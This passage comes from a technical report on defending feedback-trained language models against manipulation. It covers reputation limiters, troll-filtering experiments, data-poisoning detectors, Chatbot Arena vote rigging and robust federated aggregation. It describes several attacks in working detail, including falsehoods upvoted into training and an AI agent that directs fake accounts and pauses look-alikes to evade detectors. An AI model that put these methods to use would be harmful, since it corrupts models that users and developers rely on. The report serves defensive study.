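Suppose n is 10,000 and c is 1, so newcomers start with a reputation of 0.0001. If each rating from an honest rater would cut the loss by 0.1 when counted in full, the rater's reputation grows by a factor of 1.1 with every item rated. Their ratings count in full once 0.0001 × 1.1ᵏ reaches 1, which takes 97 items.

| Items rated | Weight of the next rating |
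|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 24 | 0.1% |
| 48 | 1% |
| 73 | 10% |
| 97 | 100% |

Those 97 ratings would have cut the loss by 9.7 if the system had counted them in full. Under the limiter they cut it by about 1, so the system wastes roughly nine tenths of this person's potential contribution while it checks them. Someone whose ratings help by only 0.02 each would need to rate 466 items.

Guarding against a million fake accounts instead of 10,000 raises the wait from 97 items to 145. With 10,000 fake accounts, accepting 100 times as much damage cuts the wait from 97 items to 49.

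Few people rate anything 97 times. Of the 1.5 million Yelp users in Molavi Kakhki and colleagues' data, only 15% had written more than five reviews. The Google developers in Nam and colleagues' study pressed thumb buttons so rarely that, at that rate, one of them would need about 31 years to reach 97 votes. Implicit feedback from their follow-up messages would reach 97 signals in a little over two years. But a signal helps someone's reputation only if the system later checks whether it was right, so the wait would be longer.

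### Why no design can avoid the wait

Resnick and Sami's Influence Limiter discards an amount of information from each honest rater that grows with log(n/c). In 2008, they proved that any (n, c)-robust system must, in the worst case, discard information of the order of log(n/c) from every honest rater. The Influence Limiter's worst-case loss is therefore within a constant factor of the minimum possible.

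In the proof, an attacker's accounts rate at random. Suppose 10,000 accounts answer yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin. After 13 questions, about one of them will have a perfect record by luck, since the chance of that is 1 in 2¹³, or 1 in 8,192. The system can't distinguish that account from an honest expert with the same record, so it must withhold full trust from both until luck is an unlikely explanation. With more fake accounts, longer lucky streaks become likely, so the wait grows. A system that had to withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts would have to ignore everyone, however long their records.

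The result applies to systems that judge people by their ratings alone. A developer that checks identities or charges for accounts has other evidence and can set n at the number of accounts an attacker could realistically obtain.

The guarantee also covers only immediate damage. A rating can distort how the system interprets later ratings, and the Influence Limiter doesn't penalize the rater for that. Resnick and Sami consider this a particular concern for recommender systems, because they often use well-known algorithms whose reactions an attacker can predict. The problem may be worse for a language model, because learning from one piece of feedback can affect its answers on many subjects.

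### Protecting every honest group at once

The Influence Limiter needs many ratings from the same source that the same target can check. In a large community, two people may deal with each other only once. Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, designed a protocol for such communities. In each round, two of the N users get a chance to interact. If both accept, each receives a payoff between −ρ and ρ. For any group H of honest users who follow the protocol, the expected total payoff after T rounds satisfies

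payoff(H) ≥ best(H) − O(ρ · ∛(N · T²))

best(H) is what the group would have earned if its members had always interacted with each other and never with outsiders. The O means that the formula leaves out a constant factor. Nobody has to know who belongs to H, and the guarantee holds for every honest group at the same time, including groups with incompatible tastes.

The protocol keeps a table with the probability that each pair of users should interact. All the probabilities start at 1, so everyone trusts everyone. After each round, a learning algorithm raises some and lowers others in small steps. If outsiders were exploiting group H, joining every pair inside H and cutting H off from everyone else would improve the payoffs. The algorithm is guaranteed to do nearly as well as if it had kept making the best adjustment of this kind, so no group can do much worse than it would have on its own.

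Christiano assumes that at least one of three conditions on the payoffs holds: users can pay each other, only one side has anything at stake (as when someone chooses a film), or both sides of an honest interaction expect to gain equally. Christiano also assumes that the system can verify identities and that interactions happen one at a time.

The loss from learning whom to trust falls slowly. If each user has k opportunities to interact on average, the bound on loss per user is about ρ · k^(2/3), so halving the bound on loss per opportunity takes eight times as many opportunities. Christiano also proved that no protocol can guarantee a total loss below the order of ρ · √(N · T), so halving the guaranteed loss per opportunity takes at least four times as many under any protocol.

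His main example is a community in which people do each other favours. Suppose that with each favour the giver loses 1 and the receiver gains 2 on average, getting 4 half the time and nothing otherwise. A receiver who gets nothing can't tell bad luck from cheating. If the missing constant is 1, honest users are sure to come out ahead after about 120 rounds per user when 90% of the community is honest, and after about 4,100 when 50% is.

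Christiano estimates that plausible versions of this example need tens of thousands of interactions per user, which better bounds might reduce to hundreds. The conference version, Christiano (2016), *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, emphasises that the protocol works even if most users are malicious, and that it needs only a constant number of interactions per user. This number can be large, but it doesn't grow with the size of the community.

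The protocol limits the harm from each fake account, but Christiano concedes that the limit is too loose to discourage someone from creating many. He suggests that newcomers could pay a deposit to cover any damage they do. Three years later, *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (Christiano, 2017) still listed entry fees of this kind as an open problem.

That dissertation covers a closely related case, in which a system makes decisions for users and learns from the losses they report. If a share α of the users is manipulative, each user's extra loss over k decisions is roughly √(k · α). With α at 10% and the constant again set to 1, this is about 0.3 after one decision and 3 after a hundred, so the extra loss per decision becomes negligible only after many decisions. The bound improves greatly if the system has data on who is friends with whom, because it then depends on the fraction of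 honest users' friends who are manipulative. If that fraction is 0.1%, the extra loss on the first decision would be about 0.03.

This theory leaves two problems unsolved for a chatbot's developer. Users normally rate only the answer they saw, so the developer doesn't learn how they would have rated the alternatives. Christiano proved that with such limited feedback and many possible actions, pooling data robustly is, in the worst case, hardly better than letting each user learn alone. The guarantee for every group also depends on being able to treat groups differently. People with different tastes can receive different film recommendations, but a single model shared by everyone can't suit both users who want comments in code and users who don't. Tailoring Composer to individual organisations, as Cursor is exploring, would bring it closer to the setting the theory covers.

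### New names, patient attackers and bought records

Someone who has ruined their reputation can return under a new name, which is called whitewashing. They gain from this whenever a new account has more influence than their old one. Prost describes Sporas, an early reputation system that removed this incentive by starting newcomers at the lowest possible reputation, but this also disadvantages honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick, whose work Prost reviews, showed that a community has to distrust newcomers if people can easily get new names. They also proposed giving each person one free pseudonym that they can't replace, and showed how to build this with cryptography, though somebody would still have to make sure that each person got only one.

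The Influence Limiter slows whitewashing but doesn't prevent it. A disgraced account has a reputation of 0, and a new one in the example above has 0.0001. The developer must therefore set n according to how many accounts an attacker could ever open, including replacements. For every $2,600 spent on 10,000 accounts at $0.26 each, an attacker can do damage equal to one completely wrong prediction.

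A patient attacker can instead behave well and attack later. After 97 helpful ratings, an account in the example has a reputation of just over 1, enough to ruin one prediction completely. After 100 more, it has about 11. The guarantee still holds because, apart from the tiny starting allowance, the account can't undo more good than it has done. But this calculation counts all losses equally, whatever the subject. Someone could earn a reputation by voting sensibly on recipes, perhaps with a language model choosing the votes, and use it on one obscure medical question. Keeping a separate reputation for each subject would prevent this, but honest people would then need 97 rated items in every subject.

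Attackers may be able to buy trusted accounts instead of earning trust themselves. *SecuritySnack*, a report on account sellers by the security company DomainTools, describes a shop that offers Google Ads accounts with "high trust" for between £5 and €300. Another shop sells TikTok accounts that have already passed China's real-name check. A buyer benefits from the previous owner's good behaviour and has no reason to continue it.

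Prost proposes making reputation depend on the weakest of several signals, so that inflating one of them achieves nothing. He tested the rule only in simulations with synthetic data, where networks of fake identities lost rank once they grew beyond a small size. The rule also made honest accounts' rankings a less accurate measure of the quality of their work.

### Wikipedia's version: does the edit survive?

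All of these methods except caps and network limits need a later outcome to check feedback against. On Wikipedia, the article's history can provide one. Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Pye (2008), in *Robust Content-Driven Reputation*, scored an edit by whether it moved the article towards a later version written by someone else:

quality = [d(before, later) − d(edited, later)] / d(before, edited)

Here d is the amount of text that differs between two versions. Suppose an edit changes 10 words. If a later version differs from the original by 12 words and from the edited version by 4, the edit's quality is (12 − 4)/10 = 0.8. An edit scores 1 if later authors leave it untouched and −1 if they completely reverse it. Authors gain or lose reputation in proportion to the size and quality of their edits, and the judgments of later authors with high reputations count for more.

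A basic reputation system that rewards authors when their edits survive is easy to cheat. An attacker can use one account to delete an article and another to restore it immediately. Later authors build on the restored text, so the second account gains reputation for doing nothing useful. The first account loses reputation, but the attacker can abandon that account. An attacker can also make an edit and then use other accounts to add small changes on top, so that the edit appears to have survived.

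Chatterjee and colleagues fixed this by preventing an edit from raising its author's reputation above that of the people who wrote the earlier and later versions used to judge it. They proved that if all of an attacker's accounts have reputations below some level r, none can rise above r unless it makes an edit that authors with reputations of at least r build on. An attacker can therefore rise above r only by contributing something useful.

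Under this rule, nobody could ever gain reputation if everyone started at zero. The researchers therefore let an edit earn reputation without this limit if it lasted long enough without a negative verdict. This is safe only if enough independent people read the page. The researchers tested their methods on 100,000 articles and 56 million revisions from the French Wikipedia, and found that the protections didn't make reputation worse at predicting whether an author's future edits would last.

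### What could play this role for a language model?

Cursor scores Composer partly by whether its edits stay in the codebase. A model developer could score users the same way, by whether the edits they approved lasted. This is a much weaker check on honesty than edit survival on Wikipedia, because the person who approves an edit often also decides whether to keep it. Someone who wants Composer to write insecure code can approve it in a private project and leave it there indefinitely. Honest users may also keep insecure code, since it runs normally.

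Better evidence would come from events the voter doesn't control. A colleague might reject the change in review, a test written by someone else might fail, or another programmer might later have to repair the code. These outcomes can take weeks, which is too slow for a model that retrains every five hours. But they could still help set trust weights, because a person's reliability probably changes more slowly than the model does. The developer could train on today's votes using weights based on how last month's votes turned out.

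Most conversations leave no such trail. A developer could ask vetted raters to judge a random sample of answers and raise the weight of users whose votes had predicted the raters' verdicts. A small vetted group could then help identify many reliable users. But if the raters checked one vote in 100, a user in the earlier example would have to cast about 9,700 votes to earn full weight. Checking more of the newcomers' votes would shorten the wait, but an attacker could fill the raters' queue with fake newcomers. Users who noticed something that the vetted raters consistently missed would never earn any weight.

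A company's employees could also share a reputation. A hundred of them could together reach 97 checked votes after about one each. The developer would then have to trust the company to keep attackers out, and one careless team could reduce every other employee's influence.

Critics may also have a harder time earning trust than people who approve of what the model does. Developers can watch what happens to code that someone accepts, but rejected code goes unused, so there is usually no evidence of whether the rejection was right. Prost's simulations of scientific publishing had a similar problem, in that the system could rarely settle whether a criticism was justified because the evidence was seldom available. A system that raised weights only after a confirmed outcome would therefore tend to give more influence to people who accept the model's answers than to people who correct them.

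## How well does anomaly detection find bad feedback?

Anomaly detection catches crude attackers but misses most of those who try to look normal. It generally works better on an account's whole record than on individual votes. If attackers are rare, most of the accounts flagged by even an accurate detector will belong to honest people, so what the developer does with flagged feedback matters a great deal.

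### One vote, one account or many accounts

A detector can examine a single piece of feedback, the history of one account, or the similarities between accounts. Hillel and colleagues studied an attacker who upvotes a falsehood whenever the model states it. Each vote looks like it came from an ordinary user who asked a question and liked the answer, and they call such feedback "malicious but protocol-compliant". If the falsehood is about an invented animal, 200 votes about that animal would stand out in the account's history. If the attacker spreads them over 40 accounts and adds votes on other subjects, each account looks ordinary. Only a comparison between accounts could then show that they all upvote claims about the same animal.

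Judging a person's voting history requires several votes from that person, and most people cast few. Comparing accounts with each other takes a lot of computation because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of accounts. A service with 10,000 accounts has about 50 million pairs to compare.

### Meta's test with helpers and trolls

Researchers at Meta ran an early direct test. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, took real chat messages and simulated the people who labelled them as safe or unsafe. They trained a small classifier on those labels and measured its errors on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. Half of the simulated users were helpers, who always gave the right label, and half were trolls. Each user labelled about ten messages and each run used 200, so a run had roughly 20 users. The benchmark, SafetyMix,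 has several types of troll:

- Standard trolls give the wrong label 80% of the time.
- Master trolls do the same, but with messages that are hard to classify.
- Lazy trolls label at random 80% of the time.
- Safe trolls mark everything as safe, and unsafe trolls mark everything as unsafe.
- Gaslight trolls supply only hard, unsafe messages and mark them all as safe.

The filters all flag labels that disagree with a model's predictions. The team split the data into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and compared its predictions with the users' labels in the part left out. One filter deleted each label that disagreed with the prediction. Another deleted everything from a user whose labels disagreed too often. A third deleted everything from the worst users, then deleted the remaining suspicious labels. The table gives the final classifier's error rate, which would be 50% with guessing.

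| Users mixed with helpers | No defence | Delete labels | Delete users | Do both | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard trolls | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Master trolls | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Safe trolls | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe trolls | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Lazy trolls | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Gaslight trolls | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |
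| None (all helpers) | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |

The combined filter removed most of the damage from standard trolls. Deleting users alone did less well, partly because a standard troll still gives the right label a fifth of the time. Flipping suspicious labels instead of deleting them left a higher error rate of 23%.

A softer method scores each label by combining the label itself with the user's record:

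score = α · f + (1 − α) · g

Here f is the probability that the model gives to the user's label, g is the average of f over the same user's other labels, and α sets the balance between the two. With α at 0.5, a surprising label (f = 0.2) scores 0.55 if the user's other labels average 0.9, but 0.3 if they average 0.4. A cut-off of 0.5 would keep the first and delete the second. This method left an error rate of 15% with standard trolls, and it was the only user-based filter that did no harm when everyone was honest.

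The combined filter worked against standard trolls, but it also deleted many correct labels. It caught 83% of the wrong labels, and only 54% of the labels it deleted were wrong. In a run with 200 labels, of which about 80 are wrong, it would remove 66 wrong labels and about 57 of the 120 correct ones. The filter still helped the classifier because the wrong labels were so harmful.

### Why filtering made the gaslight trolls more harmful

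Against gaslight trolls, every filter that deleted data made the classifier worse. The filters depend on a model that has learned from the same users. The helpers supplied only ordinary messages, so nobody labelled the hard ones correctly, and the model could learn from the trolls that hard messages were safe. Its predictions then matched the trolls' labels. The filter for single labels caught only 12% of the wrong labels, and 71% of the labels it deleted were correct. It probably deleted many of the helpers' "unsafe" labels, because a model trained on so many false "safe" labels would give them a low probability.

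It is harder to explain why the error rose from 21% to 38% when the team deleted whole users, since by the published count that filter removed 63% of the wrong labels and no correct ones. Ju and colleagues suggest only that the difficulty of the messages and the one-sided labels may both have raised the error. Chance may also have contributed, since the results are averages over ten runs with about 20 users each.

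A language model is in much the same position when an attacker picks an obscure subject. If no honest user votes on it, the filter has nothing to compare the attacker's votes with.

### What happened with a real chatbot's users

Ju and colleagues also tested their approach on messages that people had typed to BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Crowdworkers judged whether 527 messages from 81 conversations were good replies. Scoring each message together with the same person's other messages identified the bad ones better than scoring it alone. The team published this result only as a graph. The result is indirect evidence about feedback because it concerns what people typed rather than how they voted.

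*BlenderBot 3* (2022), Meta's report on the chatbot, described a plan to filter later training data by user. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, tried this on 94,428 real thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. They deleted every vote from users who disagreed too often with a model's predictions, and the resulting reward model's accuracy rose from 80.7% to 82.0%. A reward model trained on about 23,000 crowdworker labels reached 88.8%, so filtering closed only about a sixth of the gap. However, the comparison favoured the model trained on crowdworker labels, because crowdworkers had also labelled the test questions.

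The gain may have been small because there was less bad feedback to remove than the users' behaviour suggested. About 30% of participants had conversations that Meta classed as adversarial, for example because they were abusive. But their votes still carried information:

| Chatbot replies that crowdworkers rated good | Ordinary conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Replies the user liked | 92% | 81% |
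| Replies with no vote | 85% | 77% |
| Replies the user marked off-topic | 39% | 36% |

Likes from badly behaved users were somewhat less informative than likes from other users, but their complaints about off-topic replies were about as reliable as other users' complaints. A developer who ignored everyone who insults the chatbot would lose a lot of good feedback.

### Poisoned examples rarely look strange

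Few studies have followed up on this directly. *SAFER* notes that most studies of poisoned preference data demonstrate the weakness without exploring how to detect or correct it. Detectors that examine examples one at a time have performed poorly.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three text anomaly detectors on training data in which 2% of the examples were poisoned. Each detector flagged the most unusual 2% of examples, but most versions found none of the poisoned ones. The poisoned examples were ordinary-looking questions and answers, with no garbled or offensive text.

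*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested detectors on poisoned preferences between images. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.67, meaning that it rated a random poisoned pair as more suspicious than a random clean pair 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This was still of little practical use. At thresholds that flagged 5% of clean pairs, no detector caught more than 8.6% of the poisoned ones.

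### Fake profiles and accounts that act in lockstep

Recommender systems have faced this problem for longer. Sellers create accounts to promote a product, which is known as shilling. According to Yan and Van Roy (2018), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, one effective kind of fake profile gives the product a high rating and rates everything else as an honest customer would. Cruder profiles rate other products randomly around the site's average, or give top ratings to bestsellers to resemble many customers' profiles. Ge, Ma and colleagues (2018) observed in *Securing Behavior-based Opinion Spam Detection* that detectors catch simple review spam effectively, but spammers with better strategies evade them.

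Language models have made the better attack strategies easier to carry out. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to simulate fake customers, each with its own tastes and a memory of what it had already rated. Two fake-profile detectors found these customers harder to detect than the fake profiles from any other attack tested.

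*An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026) tests a coordinated attack in which one AI agent directs many fake accounts, telling each one whether to explore, promote the product, rate other things as camouflage or lie low. On a standard set of film ratings, a detector called PCASelectUsers caught 79% of the fake accounts from an older automated attack, and 94.5% of the accounts it flagged were fake. It caught only 29.5% of the AI-directed accounts, and 37.5% of its flags were right. Three other detectors caught between 63% and 92% of the older fakes but no more than 35% of the new ones. The new attack also put an unpopular film in the top ten recommendations for 4% of users, compared with 1.4% for the best rival method and 0.2% without an attack.

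Accounts that one person controls tend to act in lockstep, rating the same items at about the same time. A simple measure is the overlap between two accounts:

overlap = items both rated / items either rated

If two accounts rate 20 items each and have 15 in common, their overlap (shared items divided by all the items either account rated) is 15/25, or 0.6. With 2 in common, it is 2/38, or about 0.05. Choosing a threshold is hard because there are so many pairs of accounts. Suppose 10,000 honest people each rate 20 items, chosen at random from 1,000. The chance that two given people share at least five items is about 1 in 40,000, but with 50 million pairs, about 1,200 would do so. Requiring ten shared items would remove almost all of these coincidences. Real people share tastes and read the same bestseller lists, so a real threshold would have to be higher.

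The attacker can calculate the overlap too. The AI agent that directs the fake accounts does this in every round and temporarily stops using accounts that have begun to look alike. Small attacks also leave few fake accounts to compare. The smallest attack in *IndirectAD* (2025) used only five.

Lockstep detection is harder to apply to a chatbot, because users write their own prompts and seldom rate the same answer. The developer would have to compare subjects, wording and timing instead. (Federated systems can compare the model updates that devices send in.)

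Yan and Van Roy took a different approach and limited the damage without identifying the fakes. They studied recommenders whose predictions are, in effect, a blend of what honest data and fake data would each predict. As a person rates more items, it becomes clearer which data fits that person, and the fake part loses influence. If a fraction r of the data is fake and the person has rated n items, then

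average distortion ≤ (1/n) · ln(1 / (1 − r))

Suppose a system predicts likes and dislikes correctly 80% of the time. If 10% of its data is fake, it can keep this rate at 75% or above by first asking each new user for about 21 ratings. If half the data is fake, it would need about 139 ratings per new user. This guarantee covers average accuracy over all products, so the system could still make a large error on the one product an attacker targets. The method also relies on giving each person different predictions, which a chatbot with one shared model can't do.

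### Gmail's false "not spam" reports

Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users' reports that a message is or isn't spam. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an account of Google's experience, describes spammers who reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to shift the filter in their favour. Google saw at least four large attempts to do this between late November 2017 and early 2018. These attacks targeted a live system, whereas chatbot researchers have so far only simulated such attacks.

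Bursztein doesn't give the share of false reports that Google detected, and most of his advice doesn't depend on detecting them. He recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to each further report from the same person. He also recommends running a new version of the filter silently beside the old one on the same traffic, so that engineers can see what changed, and releasing it only if it correctly classifies a curated "golden" set of attacks and normal messages. A golden set works well for spam because spammers want to get large amounts of similar mail through, but a language model's developer would have to guess which obscure falsehoods to include.

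Attackers can also turn a detector against innocent people. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan gave CNN's app thousands of one-star ratings. Bursztein also reports many cases where attackers bought fake likes for other people's posts, either to cover their tracks or to get those people punished. He therefore advises against penalising anyone based on feedback alone.

### Vote-rigging on Chatbot Arena

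Chatbot Arena shows a user two answers from unnamed models, asks which is better, and uses the votes to rank models on a public leaderboard. The votes don't directly train a model, but the detection problem is similar. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed that a simple classifier that counted words could recognise a chosen model's answers with over 95% accuracy, so anonymity offers little protection. In simulations, an attacker needed 3,127 votes to raise the fifth-placed model to first, and about 206,000 conversations to cast them, because the chosen model seldom came up. Without any defences, the attack would have cost about $440, nearly all of it for building the classifier.

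The researchers worked with Chatbot Arena on defences such as logins, limits on each account and puzzles to stop bots. They also proposed rejecting or down-weighting reused prompts, so that an attacker would need a new classifier for every prompt. Each classifier would cost about $2.20, or about $450,000 for the 206,000 conversations. The site's operators said they knew of no real attempts at manipulation.

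Their anomaly test asks how surprising an account's votes would be if they came from a normal user:

T = −2 · Σᵢ ln P(xᵢ)

P(xᵢ) is the probability of a normal user casting vote xᵢ. The site simulates many normal users and flags the account if its T is higher than 99% of theirs. This catches an attacker who always backs one model and votes at random otherwise, but misses one who follows the public leaderboard in all other votes. The proposed fix is to publish a slightly falsified leaderboard to expose attackers who copy it, but this also misinforms honest readers.

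Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a more efficient attack, which they tested on a copy of the site's 1.7 million past votes. The rankings are linked, so a vote between two other models can also help the attacker's. With 20,000 votes, rigging every comparison raised a model by about ten places, while rigging only its own comparisons raised it by about four. They then tested three defences:

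- Suspending accounts that repeat the same choice many times in a row removed 80% of the gain from a simple attack in which the attacker abstained whenever the chosen model was absent. Choosing at random instead gets around this.
- The surprise test detected one form of the stronger attack. When the attackers cast about 20% of their votes normally, detection fell to 20%, and they lost less than 15% of their gain. Another form was hard to detect even without this disguise.
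- Discarding votes against a model that usually wins the comparison still left a gain of six or seven places.

The last defence would also discard a lot of honest feedback. If one model beats another 75% of the time, a quarter of honest votes go to the other model, and the filter would delete them all. This would make it hard to detect when a model had improved.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, suggest flagging people whose votes consistently help one model, and stopping users from viewing many comparisons without voting. They acknowledge that rigging remains hard to detect if a group shares the work or if people rig only some of their votes. They also describe an attack in which every vote can be honest. The attacker writes prompts in a language that suits the chosen model, then votes for the better answer. Prompts in Hungarian raised one model from 33rd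 place to 18th. Checking whether votes are plausible won't reveal this attack, so the paper proposes grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight.

In tests, the number of rigged votes an attacker needed grew roughly in line with the size of the leaderboard. Honest votes dilute this attack because they all count toward the same ranking, unlike votes on a chatbot's answers.

### Why most flagged accounts can be honest

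Suppose 1% of a service's 10,000 accounts are malicious. A detector catches 95% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It flags 95 malicious accounts and 495 honest ones, so 84% of the 590 flagged accounts are honest.

In general, if a share π of accounts is malicious and the detector flags a share d of those and a share f of the honest ones, then

honest share of flagged accounts = (1 − π)f / [(1 − π)f + πd]

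The table keeps d at 95%.

| Accounts that are malicious | Honest accounts wrongly flagged | Flagged accounts that are honest |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 5% | 84% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 98% |
| 1% | 1% | 51% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9% |

The first row uses SafetyMix's proportion of trolls, which makes any filter look much better than it would on a service where attackers are rare. On such a service, reducing false alarms matters more than catching the last few attackers. The detectors in *The Alignment Illusion* are far weaker than the one in this example. If 1% of pairs were poisoned, about 98% of the pairs that the best of those detectors flagged would be clean.

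Repeating a test increases the number of normal users who are wrongly flagged. Chatbot Arena's proposed test is designed to flag 1% of normal users each time it runs. If the site ran it on new votes every month and the results were independent, about 11% of normal users would be flagged at least once within a year.

Combining different kinds of evidence reduces false positives. Suppose the service flags an account only if its voting history looks odd and its activity closely matches that of other accounts, and each check has the error rates above. If the two checks make mistakes independently, they both flag about 90 malicious accounts and 25 honest ones, so only 22% of flagged accounts are honest. In practice, the mistakes would be correlated. For example, colleagues with unusual needs might fail both checks.

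### Deleting, down-weighting or reviewing flagged feedback

A developer can delete flagged feedback, keep it at a lower weight, or hold it until someone reviews it. The table compares these options for the 590 flagged accounts, with one unit of weight per account, assuming that a reviewer spends ten minutes on each account and judges 90% of them correctly.

| Response | Malicious weight left | Honest weight lost | Staff time |
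|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | None |
| Delete | 5 | 495 | None |
| Cut the weight to 0.1 | 14.5 | 445.5 | None |
| Review, then delete or restore | 14.5 | 49.5 | 98 hours |

Deleting flagged feedback gives the most protection and removes only 5% of the honest data. But false alarms usually fall more heavily on some users than others, and the users affected lose all influence over the model. If the false alarms were spread evenly, the loss would barely affect the model. Cutting the weight of flagged feedback to 0.1 takes almost as much from honest users as deleting it and leaves nearly three times as much malicious weight, so it is a poor compromise when the detector gives only a yes-or-no flag. Down-weighting makes more sense when the detector produces a graded score, because the developer can match the cut to the level of suspicion. It is also easy to reverse when more evidence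 arrives.

Review protects honest people best, but it is slow. If a model retrains every five hours and checking takes 98 hours, the held votes would have to go into a later update. Reviewers also need grounds for rejecting a vote. They can recognise 40 accounts praising the same invented animal, but they have little basis for overruling someone's taste in prose.

A language model used to review feedback could reject some of it because it contains information the reviewer lacks. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared answers that a model had revised with and without access to a user's feedback. When the model had fixed a fault only because of the feedback, language-model judges often preferred the worse answer. A developer could check for this problem by having people review a random sample of the feedback that the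 automated reviewer had rejected.

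## What does federated learning show about combining updates from untrusted sources?

Federated learning shows that a developer can easily limit how far any one source moves a model, but can't reliably tell a hostile source from an honest one with unusual data. Limits on each source work well when attackers are rare and only want to make the model worse in general. These limits do much less against a group that wants to change one specific behaviour, which is the greater danger for a model trained on user feedback.

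### One round, and why averaging fails

Google trains next-word prediction for its phone keyboard, Gboard, with federated learning, and Apple has used it for speech recognition in Siri. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, describe a typical round:

1. The server picks a small sample of devices and sends them the current model.
2. Each device trains the model briefly on its own data.
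3. Each device sends back an update, which lists how much it changed every parameter. The data stays on the device.
4. The server combines the updates and applies the result to the shared model.

The standard way to combine them is a weighted average:

Δ = Σᵢ wᵢ · Δᵢ, with wᵢ = nᵢ / Σⱼ nⱼ

Δᵢ is the update from device i, and nᵢ is the number of training examples on that device. Every example counts equally, so a device with more data has more influence. The server has no access to the data, so it can't check nᵢ.

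Suppose five devices have equal amounts of data, and their updates to one parameter are 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −20. The average is −3.2, so the model moves in the wrong direction even though four of the five devices agree. The attacker who sent −20 could have produced any other average t by sending 5t − 4. Giving the attacker a low trust weight doesn't help, because someone with a hundredth of the weight can send a number a hundred times as large. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no linear combination of updates can withstand even one Byzantine participant, meaning one who may send anything.

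The median of the five updates is 1.0. Dropping the highest and lowest and averaging the rest gives 0.97. Either value would move the model in the right direction.

If the −20 were instead a sincere 5.0, perhaps from someone who writes in a dialect the model handles badly, the average would be 1.8. The median would still be 1.0, the same as if this person had sent nothing, and the average without the extremes would be 1.03. The rules that protected the model from the attacker also remove nearly all of this participant's influence.

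### Six ways to combine updates

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, uses the single update that lies closest to its neighbours. It gives each update a score:

score(i) = Σⱼ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates nearest to Δᵢ

Here n is the number of participants, f is the number of attackers the server prepares for, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. In the example with −20 and f = 1, each score covers the two nearest updates. The two updates of 1.0 score 0.01 each, those of 1.1 and 0.9 score 0.02 each, and −20 scores about 878. Krum therefore uses 1.0 and discards everything else, including most of what honest participants sent. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates. Both methods require more than 2f + 2 participants and require the server to guess f, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of n.

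The coordinate-wise median takes the median separately for each parameter. The trimmed mean drops a fraction β of the values at each end, again parameter by parameter:

trimmed mean = (sum of the remaining values) / ((1 − 2β) · n)

If attackers make up more than β of the participants, some of their values can survive the trimming. Even an honest majority doesn't guarantee a good result. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example in which three honest participants send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, so the model moves in the opposite direction to the honest average.

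Clipping keeps every update but shortens the long ones:

clip(Δᵢ) = Δᵢ · min(1, τ / ‖Δᵢ‖)

With a limit τ of 2, the attacker's −20 becomes −2 and the average is 0.4. If the unusual update is instead the sincere 5.0, it becomes 2 and the average is 1.2, so that participant still affects the average. In an equally weighted average of n participants, each one can shift the result by at most τ/n. Clipping takes little more computation than plain averaging, but someone has to choose τ, and the clipped updates of several attackers can add up. Centred clipping limits each update's distance from the previous round's combined update instead of from zero.

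*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) introduces FoolsGold, a method for dealing with fake accounts. Accounts that share one goal tend to send similar updates, whereas honest participants' updates tend to vary more because their data does. FoolsGold compares the directions of participants' accumulated updates using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. In simplified form, a participant's weight is 1 minus their highest similarity to anyone else. If forty fake accounts each had a highest similarity of 0.95, each would get a weight of 0.05, for a combined weight of 2.

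FoolsGold doesn't require an estimate of the number of attackers. But it can miss a lone attacker, whose updates don't resemble anyone else's, and it can penalize honest people whose similar data makes their updates look like copies. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) notes that FoolsGold also rescales the weights so that the highest is 1, which assumes that at least one participant is honest. The same paper points out that comparing every pair of updates and storing everyone's updates takes computation and memory.

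*FLTrust* (2020) describes a rule that doesn't depend on an honest majority. The server collects a small, clean dataset and computes its own update, Δ₀, from it. Each participant then gets

trust weight = max(0, cos(Δᵢ, Δ₀))

An update at 60 degrees to the server's update gets a weight of 0.5, and one at 90 degrees or more gets zero. The server also rescales every update to the length of its own update before averaging. If the server's update were positive in the earlier example, the −20 would get no weight, and the sincere 5.0 would count the same as every other positive update.

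FLTrust works only for subjects that its dataset covers. A language model has so many parameters that an update from feedback on an unrelated subject will often be nearly orthogonal to the server's update. FLTrust gives such feedback almost no weight, whether it comes from an attacker or from the only user who knows the subject.

### How the rules compare

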